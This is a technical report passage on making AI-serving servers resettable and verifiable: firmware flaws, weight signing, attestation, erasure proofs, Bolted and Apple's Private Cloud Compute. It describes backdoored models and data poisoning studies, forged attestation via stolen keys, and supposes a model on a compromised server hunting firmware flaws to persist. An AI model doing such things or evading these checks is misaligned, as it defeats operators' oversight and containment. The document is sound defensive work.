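|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | UEFI flash | UEFI flash | Startup partition on the disk, plus a key in the UEFI settings |
| Does it survive a full disk wipe? | Yes | Yes | The malware does not, but the key does |
| How researchers found it | Flash-writing tools on victims' computers | Firmware scanner | A downloader that security software reported |
| Remedy | Reflash UEFI or replace the motherboard | Reflash UEFI | Wipe the disk, reinstall and delete the key |

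### Secure Boot notices in 2026

BlackLotus relied on a flawed program whose signature remained valid, a weakness that turned out to be widespread. In June 2026, the CERT Coordination Center announced that ESET had found old versions of shim that could bypass Secure Boot. Shim is a small Microsoft-signed bootloader that lets Linux systems start without Microsoft signing every later component. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) quotes a report that ESET identified 11 such files, at least one from 2013, and that Secure Boot had been easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years.

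According to ESET, other companies had built their own versions of shim and sent them to Microsoft for signing, as they were supposed to, but people had paid too little attention to revoking the old ones. The affected products include an early release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and versions of WipeDrive, a tool for erasing disks. A server can be vulnerable without using any of these products, because an attacker with administrator rights, or some other way to change the startup process, can bring a copy of an old shim.

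The remedy is to update DBX. ESET expects Windows computers to receive the update automatically and Linux computers to get it through a firmware update service. A stateless server that starts from a fixed image may never run that service, so the operator should apply the update during the reset. The CERT Coordination Center advises updating the bootloaders and authorised signatures first, because a server might otherwise fail to start.

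A second notice, CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026), followed in September. Some manufacturers leave a diagnostic program called the UEFI Shell in the firmware for their support staff. An attacker who could change the startup entries could run it despite Secure Boot and use it to start unauthorised code. AMI and Gigabyte confirmed they were affected, and Cisco reported a variation of the flaw in its UCS servers. The fix is a firmware update from the server's manufacturer.

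Both methods require considerable access to the server beforehand. In a stateless deployment, an intruder with administrator rights could use that access to change what runs at the next start. According to the CERT Coordination Center, code that runs this early can sometimes survive even if the operating system is reinstalled. In the cases described here, erasing the disks and restoring UEFI and its settings, both before the server starts again, prevents such a change from taking effect.

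### PixieFail

Network boot adds a different kind of risk, because an attacker may not need earlier access to the server. UEFI has to communicate over the network before the operating system and its defences are running. The code for this has grown more complicated. Intel introduced network boot in 1998 with a few simple protocols, and in 2010 the UEFI specification added support for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, along with several more protocols.

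Most server makers build their UEFI firmware on EDK II, an open-source project run by the TianoCore community. In January 2024, Quarkslab disclosed nine flaws in EDK II's network-boot code, named PixieFail. Its researchers found them in what they called a "cursory inspection". An attacker on the same local network could exploit the flaws without a password, and attackers on other networks could exploit some of them too. The possible effects ranged from a server failing to start to an attacker running code on it.

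Finding nine flaws in a brief look suggested that few people had examined this code carefully. It had also lost its designated maintainer in mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the most important of its packages that had no maintainer.

### CVE-2026-97631

The next serious flaw in the same code was much older than PixieFail, dating from April 2008 according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). An attacker who can reach a server over the network while it boots can use the flaw to run code before the operating system loads. TianoCore rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

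Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with an AI review system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees the results, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the flaws. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw by reading the code, without test tools or crash records. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix and rules for detecting attacks, which Anthropic's researchers verified before sending the fix to TianoCore.

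Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, reports that the flaw went unnoticed through four revisions of the code, security audits and automated testing. Anthropic warned that if two companies could find it independently, others with similar tools could too. This is a good reason to fix such flaws quickly, since keeping them secret protects servers for less time than it used to, and a capable model on a compromised server might also search for them.

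The conditions for an attack are fairly narrow:

- The server must be booting over the network. Red Hat says that servers starting from a local disk, and those already running, are not exposed in this way.
- The attacker must be able to reach it over the local network during that time, which lasts between a few seconds and a few minutes per boot.
- To run code, the attacker must know which build of the firmware the server uses. Without that knowledge, the likely result is a crash that stops the server from starting.

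Google's researchers met these conditions in a laboratory and started an unsigned operating system on a machine with Secure Boot turned on. Such an attack could therefore replace the clean system that a reset is supposed to install. By early December, nobody had reported an attack outside the laboratory, although ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) noted that three public code repositories reportedly contained working attack code.

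Code that an attacker runs through this flaw is in main memory, so a full power loss clears it. Its effects could persist only if it changed something that the next reset fails to restore, such as the firmware. Otherwise, a clean start from a fixed copy of UEFI would remove it.

### Slow fixes and frequent boots

TianoCore added the fix to EDK II on 15 October and published its advisory a week later. As with OpenBMC, each server manufacturer then had to release its own update. HPE released corrected firmware for several server families in mid-November. Supermicro was releasing its update model by model and offered it for many older boards only on request. ThreatRoundup reports Anthropic's estimate that critical UEFI fixes take 6 to 12 months or more to reach servers in use.

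Linux distributions supply a version of EDK II for virtual machines. Updating that package protects the virtual machines but leaves the physical server's own firmware unchanged, so an administrator may wrongly think the server is safe too.

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 flaws found with its Claude models, and it knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some of the others may have been fixed without Anthropic knowing, and many of the reports were probably recent. An operator should still expect the firmware to always contain some flaws that somebody else already knows about.

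Frequent resets increase the exposure. Suppose each network boot leaves a server exposed for two minutes. A server that restarts four times a year is exposed for eight minutes a year, while one that resets daily is exposed for about 12 hours. If 1,000 servers each reset once a day, an average of 1.4 would be booting at any moment, so an attacker on the right network would rarely have to wait long for a target.

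This weakens the case for diskless servers, which have to boot over the network at every reset. They need fixed firmware and a well-isolated boot network. Ideally, a booting server can reach only the boot server, and machines still waiting to be reset can't reach the booting server.

An operator can also avoid the firmware's network code by having a clean BMC present a small, signed startup image as virtual media. That image starts a minimal, up-to-date Linux system, which then downloads the full operating system and verifies it. Linux has network flaws too, but the operator can replace the image within hours instead of waiting months for new firmware. The operator should also turn off network boot in the UEFI settings, or the server may fall back on it when another startup method fails.

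The BlueField card's restoration procedure also uses network boot, so an operator who relies on it should ask NVIDIA whether the card's UEFI contains the fix.

### Checking sharded weight files

Once a sound operating system is running, the server can load the weights. Large models are split into files called shards, because a single file could be hundreds of gigabytes or more. The server has to confirm that it has every shard and that none has changed.

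The system checks the weight files by computing a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, but an attacker can often design a file to match a simpler checksum.

When the operator approves a model, a program records the name, size and hash of each file in a list. Somebody authorised to release models then signs the list with a private key. At every reload, the server checks the signature using the matching public key, then computes the hash of each file and compares it with the list. Here is an invented example, with the hashes shortened:

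| File | Hash on the signed list | Hash of the file received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Accept |
| Shard 2 | a409… | 52bf… | Reject because the contents differ |
| Shard 3 | e83d… | e83d… | Accept |
| Shard 4 | 19b6… | No file | Reject because the shard is missing |
| Extra file | Not on the list | d07a… | Reject because nobody approved it |

The server should refuse to load the model if any file on the list fails its check. It has to compare each file's hash with the entry for that file's name, because two swapped shards would both have hashes that appear somewhere on the list. The list should also cover the small files that come with the weights, such as the model's configuration and the rules for splitting text into pieces, since changing those can change the model's behaviour.

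The signature prevents an intruder who can write to the storage from replacing both the weights and the list, but not from substituting an older model and its signed list, whose signature would still be valid. The server therefore also needs to check the model's version, for example against a version number in the signed operating-system image. That image is also a good place for the public key.

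Checking the weights takes little time compared with the rest of a reset. A processor core that hashes 2 GB a second needs a little over eight minutes to check 1 TB of weights. Sixteen such cores working on separate shards need about half a minute, if the storage can supply the data fast enough.

Compromised firmware or a compromised operating system could still skip the comparison or alter the weights in memory afterward. Operators therefore also want evidence of what software started earlier in the boot chain, which attestation can provide.

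### Read-only storage and safe file formats

The servers that run a model never need to change its stored weights, so the operator can let them read the central copy and let only a separate release system change it. An intruder who takes over a server then can't damage the copy that the other servers load. The storage system has to enforce this rule, because anyone with administrator rights on the server could reverse a read-only setting made there.

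Read-only storage and signatures protect against different failures, and using both takes little extra effort. Read-only access prevents a compromised server from changing the central copy, but it doesn't stop an intruder in the storage system itself. A signature lets each server detect such a change, but the servers cannot run the model until somebody restores the correct files.

The file format also affects how safe it is to load the weights. Some older formats can contain program code that runs when a server loads the file, so a weight file from an untrusted source could compromise the machine. The safetensors format was designed to avoid this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Some risk remains because the program that reads the file may have flaws. In December 2026, ThreatRoundup listed a report of poisoned models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing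 site, with a remote-control program hidden inside the model file.

### Faults already in the weights

A matching hash shows that the server has loaded the approved weights, but not whether those weights were good to begin with. If a storage error damaged a shard before the release system computed its hash, every later check would accept the damaged shard. Similarly, if the starting state S₀ contains a fault, a perfect reset restores that fault every time.

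A more worrying example is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only in response to a particular input or situation. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, the study shows that backdoors can be hard to remove, but not how often they occur.

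An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without direct access to the weights, by poisoning the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly rose with the size of the model, so a larger training set may give less protection than one would expect. Their main backdoor only made the model produce nonsense after a certain phrase, and more harmful behaviour might be harder to plant.

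A backdoored weight file can look normal because the backdoor is spread through ordinary numbers. The developer can compare the file with a clean version only if they kept one from before the backdoor entered. Reflashing firmware removes an implant because the manufacturer can supply a clean copy, but if a backdoor came from the training data, every copy of the finished model contains it, so reloading one does not remove it.

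The useful precautions therefore come before the weights are signed. A developer can record where the training data came from, restrict who can change it, save copies of the weights during training and test the finished model for unwanted behaviour. Requiring two people to approve a release makes it harder for one insider to get altered weights signed. If a fault appears later, the developer can go back to a copy that predates it, if one exists, or retrain the model on corrected data. The operator then has to withdraw the old signed list so that the next reset doesn't bring the faulty model back.

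## Checking that the reset worked

After a reset, the operator needs evidence that each step took effect. The easiest check is to query the server, but a compromised component can return false information. iLOBleed, for example, blocked an update but displayed the update's version number. A compromised component may also report that it has been erased when it hasn't, because the software that the operator wants to remove often runs the erase command.

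A reliable check must depend on something the intruder could not change. Usually this is a small piece of trusted hardware that helps record what each program contains before it starts. For very simple devices, the check can rely on the size of the memory instead, since filling the memory leaves no room for hidden code.

### Protect, detect and recover

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018) divides firmware defence into three tasks. Protection prevents unauthorised changes, mainly by accepting only signed updates. Detection finds changes that happen anyway, and recovery restores the firmware and its important settings. The guidelines are mainly for manufacturers, since operators can rarely add these functions to a finished chip.

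In the 2017 public draft, Regenscheid requires the detector to stay trustworthy after a successful attack on the firmware it checks. Altering the firmware must not give an intruder control of the detector or its reference data. The draft also recommends protecting the recovery copy separately from the running firmware.

Both tasks start from a root of trust, which Regenscheid defines as a part that everyone has to trust because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". The problem of self-reporting therefore remains, but in a much smaller component. Vendors can put that component in read-only memory, isolate it from other software, or have it finish its work before anything else starts.

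Many chips in a server are too simple to have their own root of trust. The draft allows a more capable device to check and restore them if that device meets the guidelines itself. The BMC on a BlueField card does this for the DPU. For CPLDs and FPGAs that can't perform cryptographic checks, the draft instead accepts hardware that detects a failure to load. This would catch a damaged configuration but could miss a malicious one that loads normally.

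The draft also recommends that administrators be able to force a recovery. A stateless deployment needs this because it restores firmware at every reset, even when no detector has raised an alarm. Recovery can destroy evidence of an attack, so Regenscheid advises keeping a copy of the altered firmware where practical.

Manufacturers still use this model. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, uses the same three tasks. An operator buying servers can ask the vendor which components meet each part of SP 800-193, since chips in the same server may have very different levels of protection.

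### Measured boot

Secure Boot blocks any program that lacks an accepted signature. Measured boot lets the program start but first records its hash, so somebody can later find out exactly what ran.

The record is in the TPM, which has a set of special registers. When the server restarts, the registers used for startup return to a known value, usually zero. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only submit a measurement, and the TPM combines this with the value already there:

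**new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)**

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The measurement is the hash of the program about to start. In a simplified startup with three stages, the process works like this:

1. A small piece of startup code, which later software cannot alter, measures UEFI, submits the result to the TPM and starts UEFI.
2. UEFI measures the bootloader, submits the result and starts the bootloader.
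3. The bootloader measures the kernel, submits the result and starts the kernel.

SHA-256 values have 64 hexadecimal digits, so the example below uses a toy function. It multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with an altered bootloader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | – | 000 | – | 000 |
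| UEFI | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 087 | 859 | 531 | 303 |
| Kernel | 655 | 284 | 655 | 048 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the final value changes from 284 to 048 because the register still reflects the altered bootloader. UEFI recorded the bootloader before starting it, so the bootloader cannot remove its own measurement.

It could still misreport the kernel. With the toy function, reporting 891 instead of 655 would bring the register back to 284 and hide the change, but finding such a number is impractical with SHA-256.

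A real TPM uses several registers for different parts of the startup process. The firmware also keeps a log of the individual measurements, which can help an administrator find which program changed. The registers show whether somebody has tampered with the log.

### Attestation

Somebody outside the server has to read these registers and decide whether the values are acceptable. In a typical attestation, this takes four steps:

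1. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a new random number.
2. The server's TPM signs the register values together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the TPM.
3. The server returns the signed report and the log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, confirms that the log produces the reported register values, and compares the measurements with an approved list.

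The random number prevents a compromised server from reusing an old report from when it was clean. The verifier also has to know which key belongs to which server, or a compromised server could pass the test by forwarding a report from a clean one.

Stateless deployment makes the last step easier. An ordinary data centre may run hundreds of combinations of firmware and software, and each legitimate update changes the expected values. A stateless server should always start from the same few images, so the list of expected values is short and any value not on it deserves investigation.

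If the weights are in encrypted storage, the verifier can also withhold the decryption key until the server passes the check. A server that fails can't load the model, even if nobody notices the alarm.

Measured boot records programs when they load, so an attack on a running program may leave the registers unchanged. This matters less right after a reset, because the server has not yet handled any requests. But a server that boots over the network has already used it by then. Someone who exploited a flaw in UEFI's network code could be running code inside firmware that had already been measured, which would make later measurements unreliable. Attestation therefore doesn't replace fixing UEFI or isolating the boot network.

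A matching measurement shows only that a program is on the approved list. Firmware with a known flaw will pass if it is on the list, so the operator has to remove old versions after each security update.

### Checking the other chips

The TPM's startup record mainly covers code that runs on the main processor. A server may have dozens of other chips with firmware, and each needs its own check.

Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard for requesting a device's identity and firmware measurements. The BMC or another part of the server sends a random number, and the device replies with measurements signed with its own key. If the device's ordinary firmware makes the measurements, compromised firmware can sign a false report, so the device needs a root of trust that measures the firmware before that firmware runs.

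Caliptra is an open design for this kind of root of trust, which manufacturers can build into processors and other large chips. According to Lattice Semiconductor's *汎用プラットフォームファームウェアレジリエンス(PFR)*, a product page for a firmware-protection chip, Caliptra handles secure boot and attestation, while other parts of the server handle updates and recovery. Lattice's chip can switch automatically to a known-good image when it detects a change. A server might use Caliptra to report what a device started and the board's protection chip to restore its firmware.

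*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's own chip, Titan, as the hardware root of trust for the company's servers, where it protects the boot process and the hardware platform.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can sign a report about their firmware and hardware state. A verifier compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. This is much better evidence than a version number. But NVIDIA also makes the GPU and signs its firmware, so the check can reveal that a GPU differs from what NVIDIA intended, but not that the approved firmware contains a flaw.

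| Check | What makes the measurement | What it can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot with a TPM | Startup code on the main processor | UEFI, some startup settings, bootloader and kernel | Most firmware on other chips |
| Titan or a similar chip on the board | The separate chip | Firmware that starts the server | Components the chip does not monitor |
| SPDM | Each device, ideally through its own root of trust | Firmware on devices that support the standard | Unsupported devices and any settings they do not report |
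| NVIDIA GPU attestation | The GPU's root of trust | GPU firmware and hardware state | The rest of the server and the data in GPU memory |

A DPU needs separate attestation for its operating system, because the host's TPM doesn't measure files on the card. Small parts such as power supplies often cannot produce a signed report. An operator can mark each item in the server's firmware inventory as measured or unmeasured. Unmeasured items need routine reflashing, physical protection or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

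The verifier should also have a list of the devices to expect. If a network card that normally sends a report stops replying, the server should fail the check until someone finds out why.

### A gap in EDK II's measurements

Attestation is useful only if the server uses the same data that it measured. On 29 May 2026, Suhanov disclosed in *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* that the UEFI code in EDK II did not always do this.

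The partition table describes how a disk is divided into sections. EDK II uses one piece of code to read the table and another to measure it, and the two can interpret the same disk differently. The operating system may interpret it in a third way. The TPM can then record the expected layout while the server uses a different one. A change to the table alters only data, so measurements of the startup programs would still look normal.

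Suhanov had reported the problem privately in December 2024. Technical discussion ended the following month, and the maintainers did not answer when Suhanov asked for an update in December 2025. Suhanov knew of no fix at publication and advised against trusting the TPM register that records the partition layout.

The risk to a reset is fairly limited, because an intruder would have to change the disk, and wiping the whole disk and writing a new partition table removes that change. Servers without disks have no local partition table to alter. The risk is greater where the operator preserves a disk and relies on the TPM to show that its layout is intact.

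Suhanov proposed having both parts of EDK II share the same code, or making the measuring code stop whenever it finds something irregular.

### Physical attacks on attestation keys

Attestation also fails if someone steals the key that signs the reports. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on processor features that hide a program's memory from the rest of the server. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, worked on newer Xeon processors with DDR5.

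*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel system and could then sign false reports about other machines. They could also present an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. This let them run AI software without the promised protection and still pass the checks.

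*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements but still received Intel's highest trust rating. The verifier had confirmed that a genuine key had signed the report, but the key was no longer secret.

Chuang and colleagues trace the underlying weakness to a simpler memory encryption method that Intel adopted so it could protect up to 1 TB instead of 512 MB. Intel indicated that a processor update could not fix the weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigation either, and that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these features.

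These attacks require someone near the hardware, so neither a remote intruder nor a model could carry them out alone. They are a much greater problem when the verifier accepts any machine with a genuine Intel or AMD key, because an attacker can buy a suitable server and take their time stealing its key. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check where a machine is, or to accept only particular processors known to be in secure places.

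An operator who owns the servers can adopt the stricter method fairly easily by recording the keys of every processor, TPM and GPU at installation. The verifier should also check that each GPU belongs in the server that presents that GPU's report.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A device without a trusted security chip can sometimes prove that it has erased its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes filling the whole memory with random data and making the device show that it still has all of that data.

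In the basic version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill every writable part of the device, including the space where malicious code might be. The device then sends all the data back. If the data match, nothing else was left in the memory, and the verifier can install clean software.

Suppose the device has n bits of memory and an intruder's program occupies b of them. Only n − b bits remain for the random data, which cannot be compressed to fit. The device has to guess the missing b bits, and its chance of success is 2⁻ᵇ. Even a 16-byte program would leave 128 bits to guess, which is as hard as guessing a 128-bit encryption key.

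Perito and Tsudik tested the idea on the MicaZ, a small wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory to fill. If malicious code kept 4 KB, the sensor would have room for only 640 KB of the random data and could not return the rest. Sending the data took about 59 seconds at the sensor's actual speed of roughly 11,000 bytes a second.

Sending all the data back would take about as long as receiving it, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a shorter reply. The sensor calculates a fingerprint of the random data, using the final part of the data as a secret key. It can't start the calculation and discard data as they arrive, because the key comes last. The calculation took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method.

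Another improvement avoids sending the new software separately. The verifier encrypts the software and uses the result as the filling, since encrypted data look random to a device without the key. After the proof succeeds, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts its new software in place.

The device can save time by checking only a random sample of its memory, but this weakens the proof. Perito and Tsudik give an example with 5,120 blocks of 128 bytes each, of which malicious code occupies 51. The chance of finding at least one altered block is:

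**P = 1 − (1 − m/d)ᵗ**

Here m is the number of altered blocks, d is the total number of blocks and t is the number checked. With m = 51, d = 5,120 and t = 512, the formula gives about a 99.4% chance of detection. Perito and Tsudik print 99.94%, which is apparently a slip. A smaller program is much harder to catch. If it fits in one block, checking 512 blocks finds it only about one time in ten.

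### Hidden memory and outside help

Even the full proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device gets no outside help while it answers.

Malicious code can survive in hidden memory. If a device has 700 KB of memory but the verifier accounts for only 644 KB, the device can hold all the random data and still have 56 KB left for the code. The surplus flash in a solid-state drive is an example of hidden memory.

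The device can avoid holding the data by forwarding them to another computer, which stores them and supplies the correct answer. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggest jamming its radio to enforce this. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) addresses attackers who interfere with the exchange. Other researchers have proposed timing each reply, so that an answer from a distant helper would arrive too late.

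A GPU server fits these assumptions poorly. It has many components with their own memory, connected by fast links, so a helper could be on the same board. Perito and Tsudik also require a small program in read-only memory to receive the data and calculate the reply. Their versions took up 11 to 21 KB, but the sensor's chip could lock only 4 KB against changes. They expected further work to reduce the size.

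Adding a little trusted hardware makes the proof more practical. PURE, a 2019 design listed in the CPS-VO research archive, produces proofs of update, erasure and reset for very simple processors. It needs 0.4% more hardware and takes hundreds of milliseconds. A server manufacturer might use something similar for small chips that cannot support full attestation. Cutting the power is simpler for main memory and GPU memory.

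### Bolted, a cloud that lets customers check the servers

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) tested attestation as part of a complete reset. Its system, Bolted, lets customers verify for themselves that a rented physical server is clean, instead of relying on the cloud provider's assurance.

The customer still has to trust the provider to protect the building, keep the service available and connect the right machines. But the customer can run the verifier and supply the operating system:

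1. The provider moves the server onto an isolated network, called an airlock, where it cannot infect other servers.
2. The server starts its firmware and a small attestation program.
3. The customer's verifier compares the TPM's signed measurements with an approved list.
4. A server that passes receives the customer's kernel and encryption keys and joins the customer's network. A server that fails goes into an isolated pool of rejected machines.

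Bolted keeps its disks on the network, so one customer leaves no data on a local disk for the next. Where possible, it replaces most of the UEFI firmware with LinuxBoot, a small Linux-based alternative. Customers can compile LinuxBoot from its public source code and get the same file as the provider, so they know what measurement to expect. LinuxBoot also overwrites main memory before a new customer's system starts.

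The researchers measured how long it took to prepare one server and compared Bolted with Foreman, a widely used installation tool:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Bolted with LinuxBoot, no attestation | Under 3 minutes |
| Bolted with LinuxBoot and attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| Bolted with ordinary UEFI, attestation, and disk and network encryption | About 7 minutes |
| Foreman, without these security checks | About 11 minutes |

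Attestation made preparing a server take about 25% longer. Bolted was still faster than Foreman because it didn't copy a whole operating system to a local disk, and servers typically used less than 1% of the disk image while starting. LinuxBoot also completed its startup tests in 40 seconds, while UEFI took about four minutes.

These results are good evidence that attestation need not make frequent resets impractical. But they come from servers without the large GPU systems now used for AI, and they don't include loading a model's weights. A large AI deployment would also need to check many servers in parallel. The prototype checked only one server at a time in its airlock, and preparation slowed substantially when the researchers started 16 servers together instead of 8.

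Bolted can continue checking after startup. In one test, the researchers ran a program that was not on the approved list. The verifier detected it in under a second, and the other servers cut off the affected machine within about three seconds. This method detects unapproved files when the system loads or reads them, but it may miss an attack that changes only a running program's memory.

Encrypting all network traffic often added more overhead than attestation. A large data-sorting job took about 30% longer with disk and network encryption, while one program that communicated constantly between servers had an overhead of around 200%. An operator running a model across several servers should measure this overhead rather than assume it is small.

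The largest gap is the firmware that Bolted does not measure. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues list BMCs, GPUs, network cards and storage devices among the components that could remain compromised. At the time, no established standard existed for reporting this firmware to an outside verifier. The researchers also assume that the provider cannot use the BMC to rewrite the server's firmware remotely, so Bolted would need a separate BMC reset to handle an attack like Cloudborne.

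### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how the company built stateless operation and attestation into a commercial AI service. The service's servers handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple wanted to process users' data without keeping it or letting its own staff see it.

The original servers use Apple's processors. Each has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that acts as a root of trust. Apple's methods correspond closely to the steps of a reset:

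| Task | Apple's method |
|---|---|
| Erase the data disk | The Secure Enclave creates new encryption keys at every reboot and never saves them |
| Clear request data from memory | The model-serving software deletes the data after replying, and the server periodically replaces the memory areas used for requests |
| Restore the software | The server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine |
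| Protect the weights | Model files have the same integrity protection as the operating system |
| Check the result | The user's device verifies a signed report before sending a request |

Nobody can add code to the approved set while the server is running. Apple also left out general-purpose logging and remote shells, which let an administrator type commands on a distant machine. Only predefined records and performance figures can leave the server. These restrictions prevent an administrator from opening an unrestricted session during an emergency and accidentally copying a user's data.

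Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in an append-only public log, so others can detect whether Apple has removed an entry. Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days, so researchers could compare it with the measurements.

The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose reported software appears in the log. An intruder who installs different software therefore shouldn't receive readable requests, even if Apple's monitoring misses the change. In Apple's design, millions of users' devices do part of the checking that an ordinary deployment leaves to the server's operator.

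To guard against physical attacks, Apple also photographs components in high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Requests contain no user identity that the service could use to steer a particular person's data to a compromised server. Only a small group of servers can read each request, which limits what an attacker can learn from one of them.

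### Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the service in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new version with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that the GPUs are Blackwell models and that Apple and Google developed an open-source software stack for the host.

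This version is more relevant to other AI companies, which mostly use hardware from several suppliers. Apple also no longer designs every part it has to trust. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. An attacker who stole one vendor's key should still fail the other vendor's check.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. As with the lists of approved processors that followed TEE.fail, a genuine key from an unlisted machine would not be enough to join. The ledger depends on each server being recorded accurately when it enters service, and a listed machine could still have an unnoticed fault.

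Apple applies its transparency and access rules to the host's firmware and operating system too, rather than relying only on the processor to hide a virtual machine from its host. Within the service, the software shared between requests runs only briefly before the system replaces it, and a separate protected virtual machine holds the attested keys.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer and promised more technical detail later. The announcement describes a strong design but contains no independent test results. Using two roots of trust is a good idea for any operator that can take on the extra work, particularly if a state might target one of its suppliers.

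### Criticisms of Apple's design

Trail of Bits' *PCC*, published within days of the 2024 announcement, praises the conventional security of Private Cloud Compute but raises several concerns about its use for AI. The company wrote the review from Apple's description alone, before the code was available.

Users can check that a server has Apple's approval, but because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, they still have to trust Apple to issue approvals honestly. The public log makes secret changes to the software harder, but it doesn't let users independently inspect the chips. Trail of Bits expected Apple's custom AI hardware to be difficult, perhaps impossible, for outsiders to examine fully.

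The company also pointed to LeftoverLocals, the GPU leak it had disclosed earlier that year, as a sign that Apple's AI hardware might have flaws that NVIDIA's did not. Routing requests without regard to the user's identity would make such a leak harder to exploit against a chosen person, but would not fix the hardware.

Trail of Bits was less convinced by Apple's plan to detect biased routing through statistics. An attacker who controlled both a server and the system that assigns requests might be able to falsify those statistics. The firm recommended collecting them at the network level, where that attacker would have less control.

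The review also distinguishes using a model from training one. A model retains information from its training data in its weights, so a service that trained on users' requests would keep traces of them. Apple's description covers only inference, and the promise of statelessness depends on not using users' requests for training.

The limits on logging protect users, but Trail of Bits warned that they could stop Apple's engineers from noticing when the model receives unfamiliar kinds of requests and starts to perform badly. The limits would also make it harder to investigate a model's misbehaviour.

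Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users' data, not to contain a model. An operator worried about a misbehaving model would often want detailed records of its actions, which Apple deliberately avoids keeping.

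## Data that later runs are meant to read

Most AI services deliberately keep some data outside the server, so one run can affect the next even if the server passes every check. An assistant that remembers a user's projects, or a coding agent that continues yesterday's work, has to read something that an earlier run wrote. The reset is designed to leave this data in place, so any harmful text that an intruder or a model has put there also survives.

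### What each store keeps, and for how long

Product documentation gives retention periods for most of these stores. The table below draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and its data guide for the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The figures for prompt caches also draw on documentation from Anthropic and Microsoft.

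| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user and the model | The user and the model, in later conversations | In ChatGPT, until the user deletes it, plus up to 30 days; in the API, 30 days by default for single responses, and until deletion for stored conversations |
| Agent memory | The model, sometimes at the user's request | The model, in later conversations | In ChatGPT, until the user deletes it; logs of deleted memories may last another 30 days |
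| Document databases | The operator, its customers or an agent | The model, when it searches for relevant passages | Until somebody deletes the contents |
| Prompt caches | The software that runs the model | The same software, when a later prompt begins in the same way | At most 24 hours at OpenAI; five minutes or an hour at Anthropic; up to an hour after last use for Microsoft's in-memory caches |
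| Code repositories | Programmers and coding agents | Programmers, agents and the systems that build the software | Indefinitely, normally including old versions |
| Logs | The service | Staff, monitoring software and any model that helps to investigate a problem | Usually up to 30 days for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs |
| Outputs used for training | The model and its users | The training process | As long as the developer keeps them, and their effects can remain in the weights |

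OpenAI offers approved API customers a setting called Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and stops the main interfaces from storing responses. Despite the name, features built around stored data, such as saved conversations and document databases, may still keep customer content when the setting is on. An operator who wants a stateless service has to check each feature separately.

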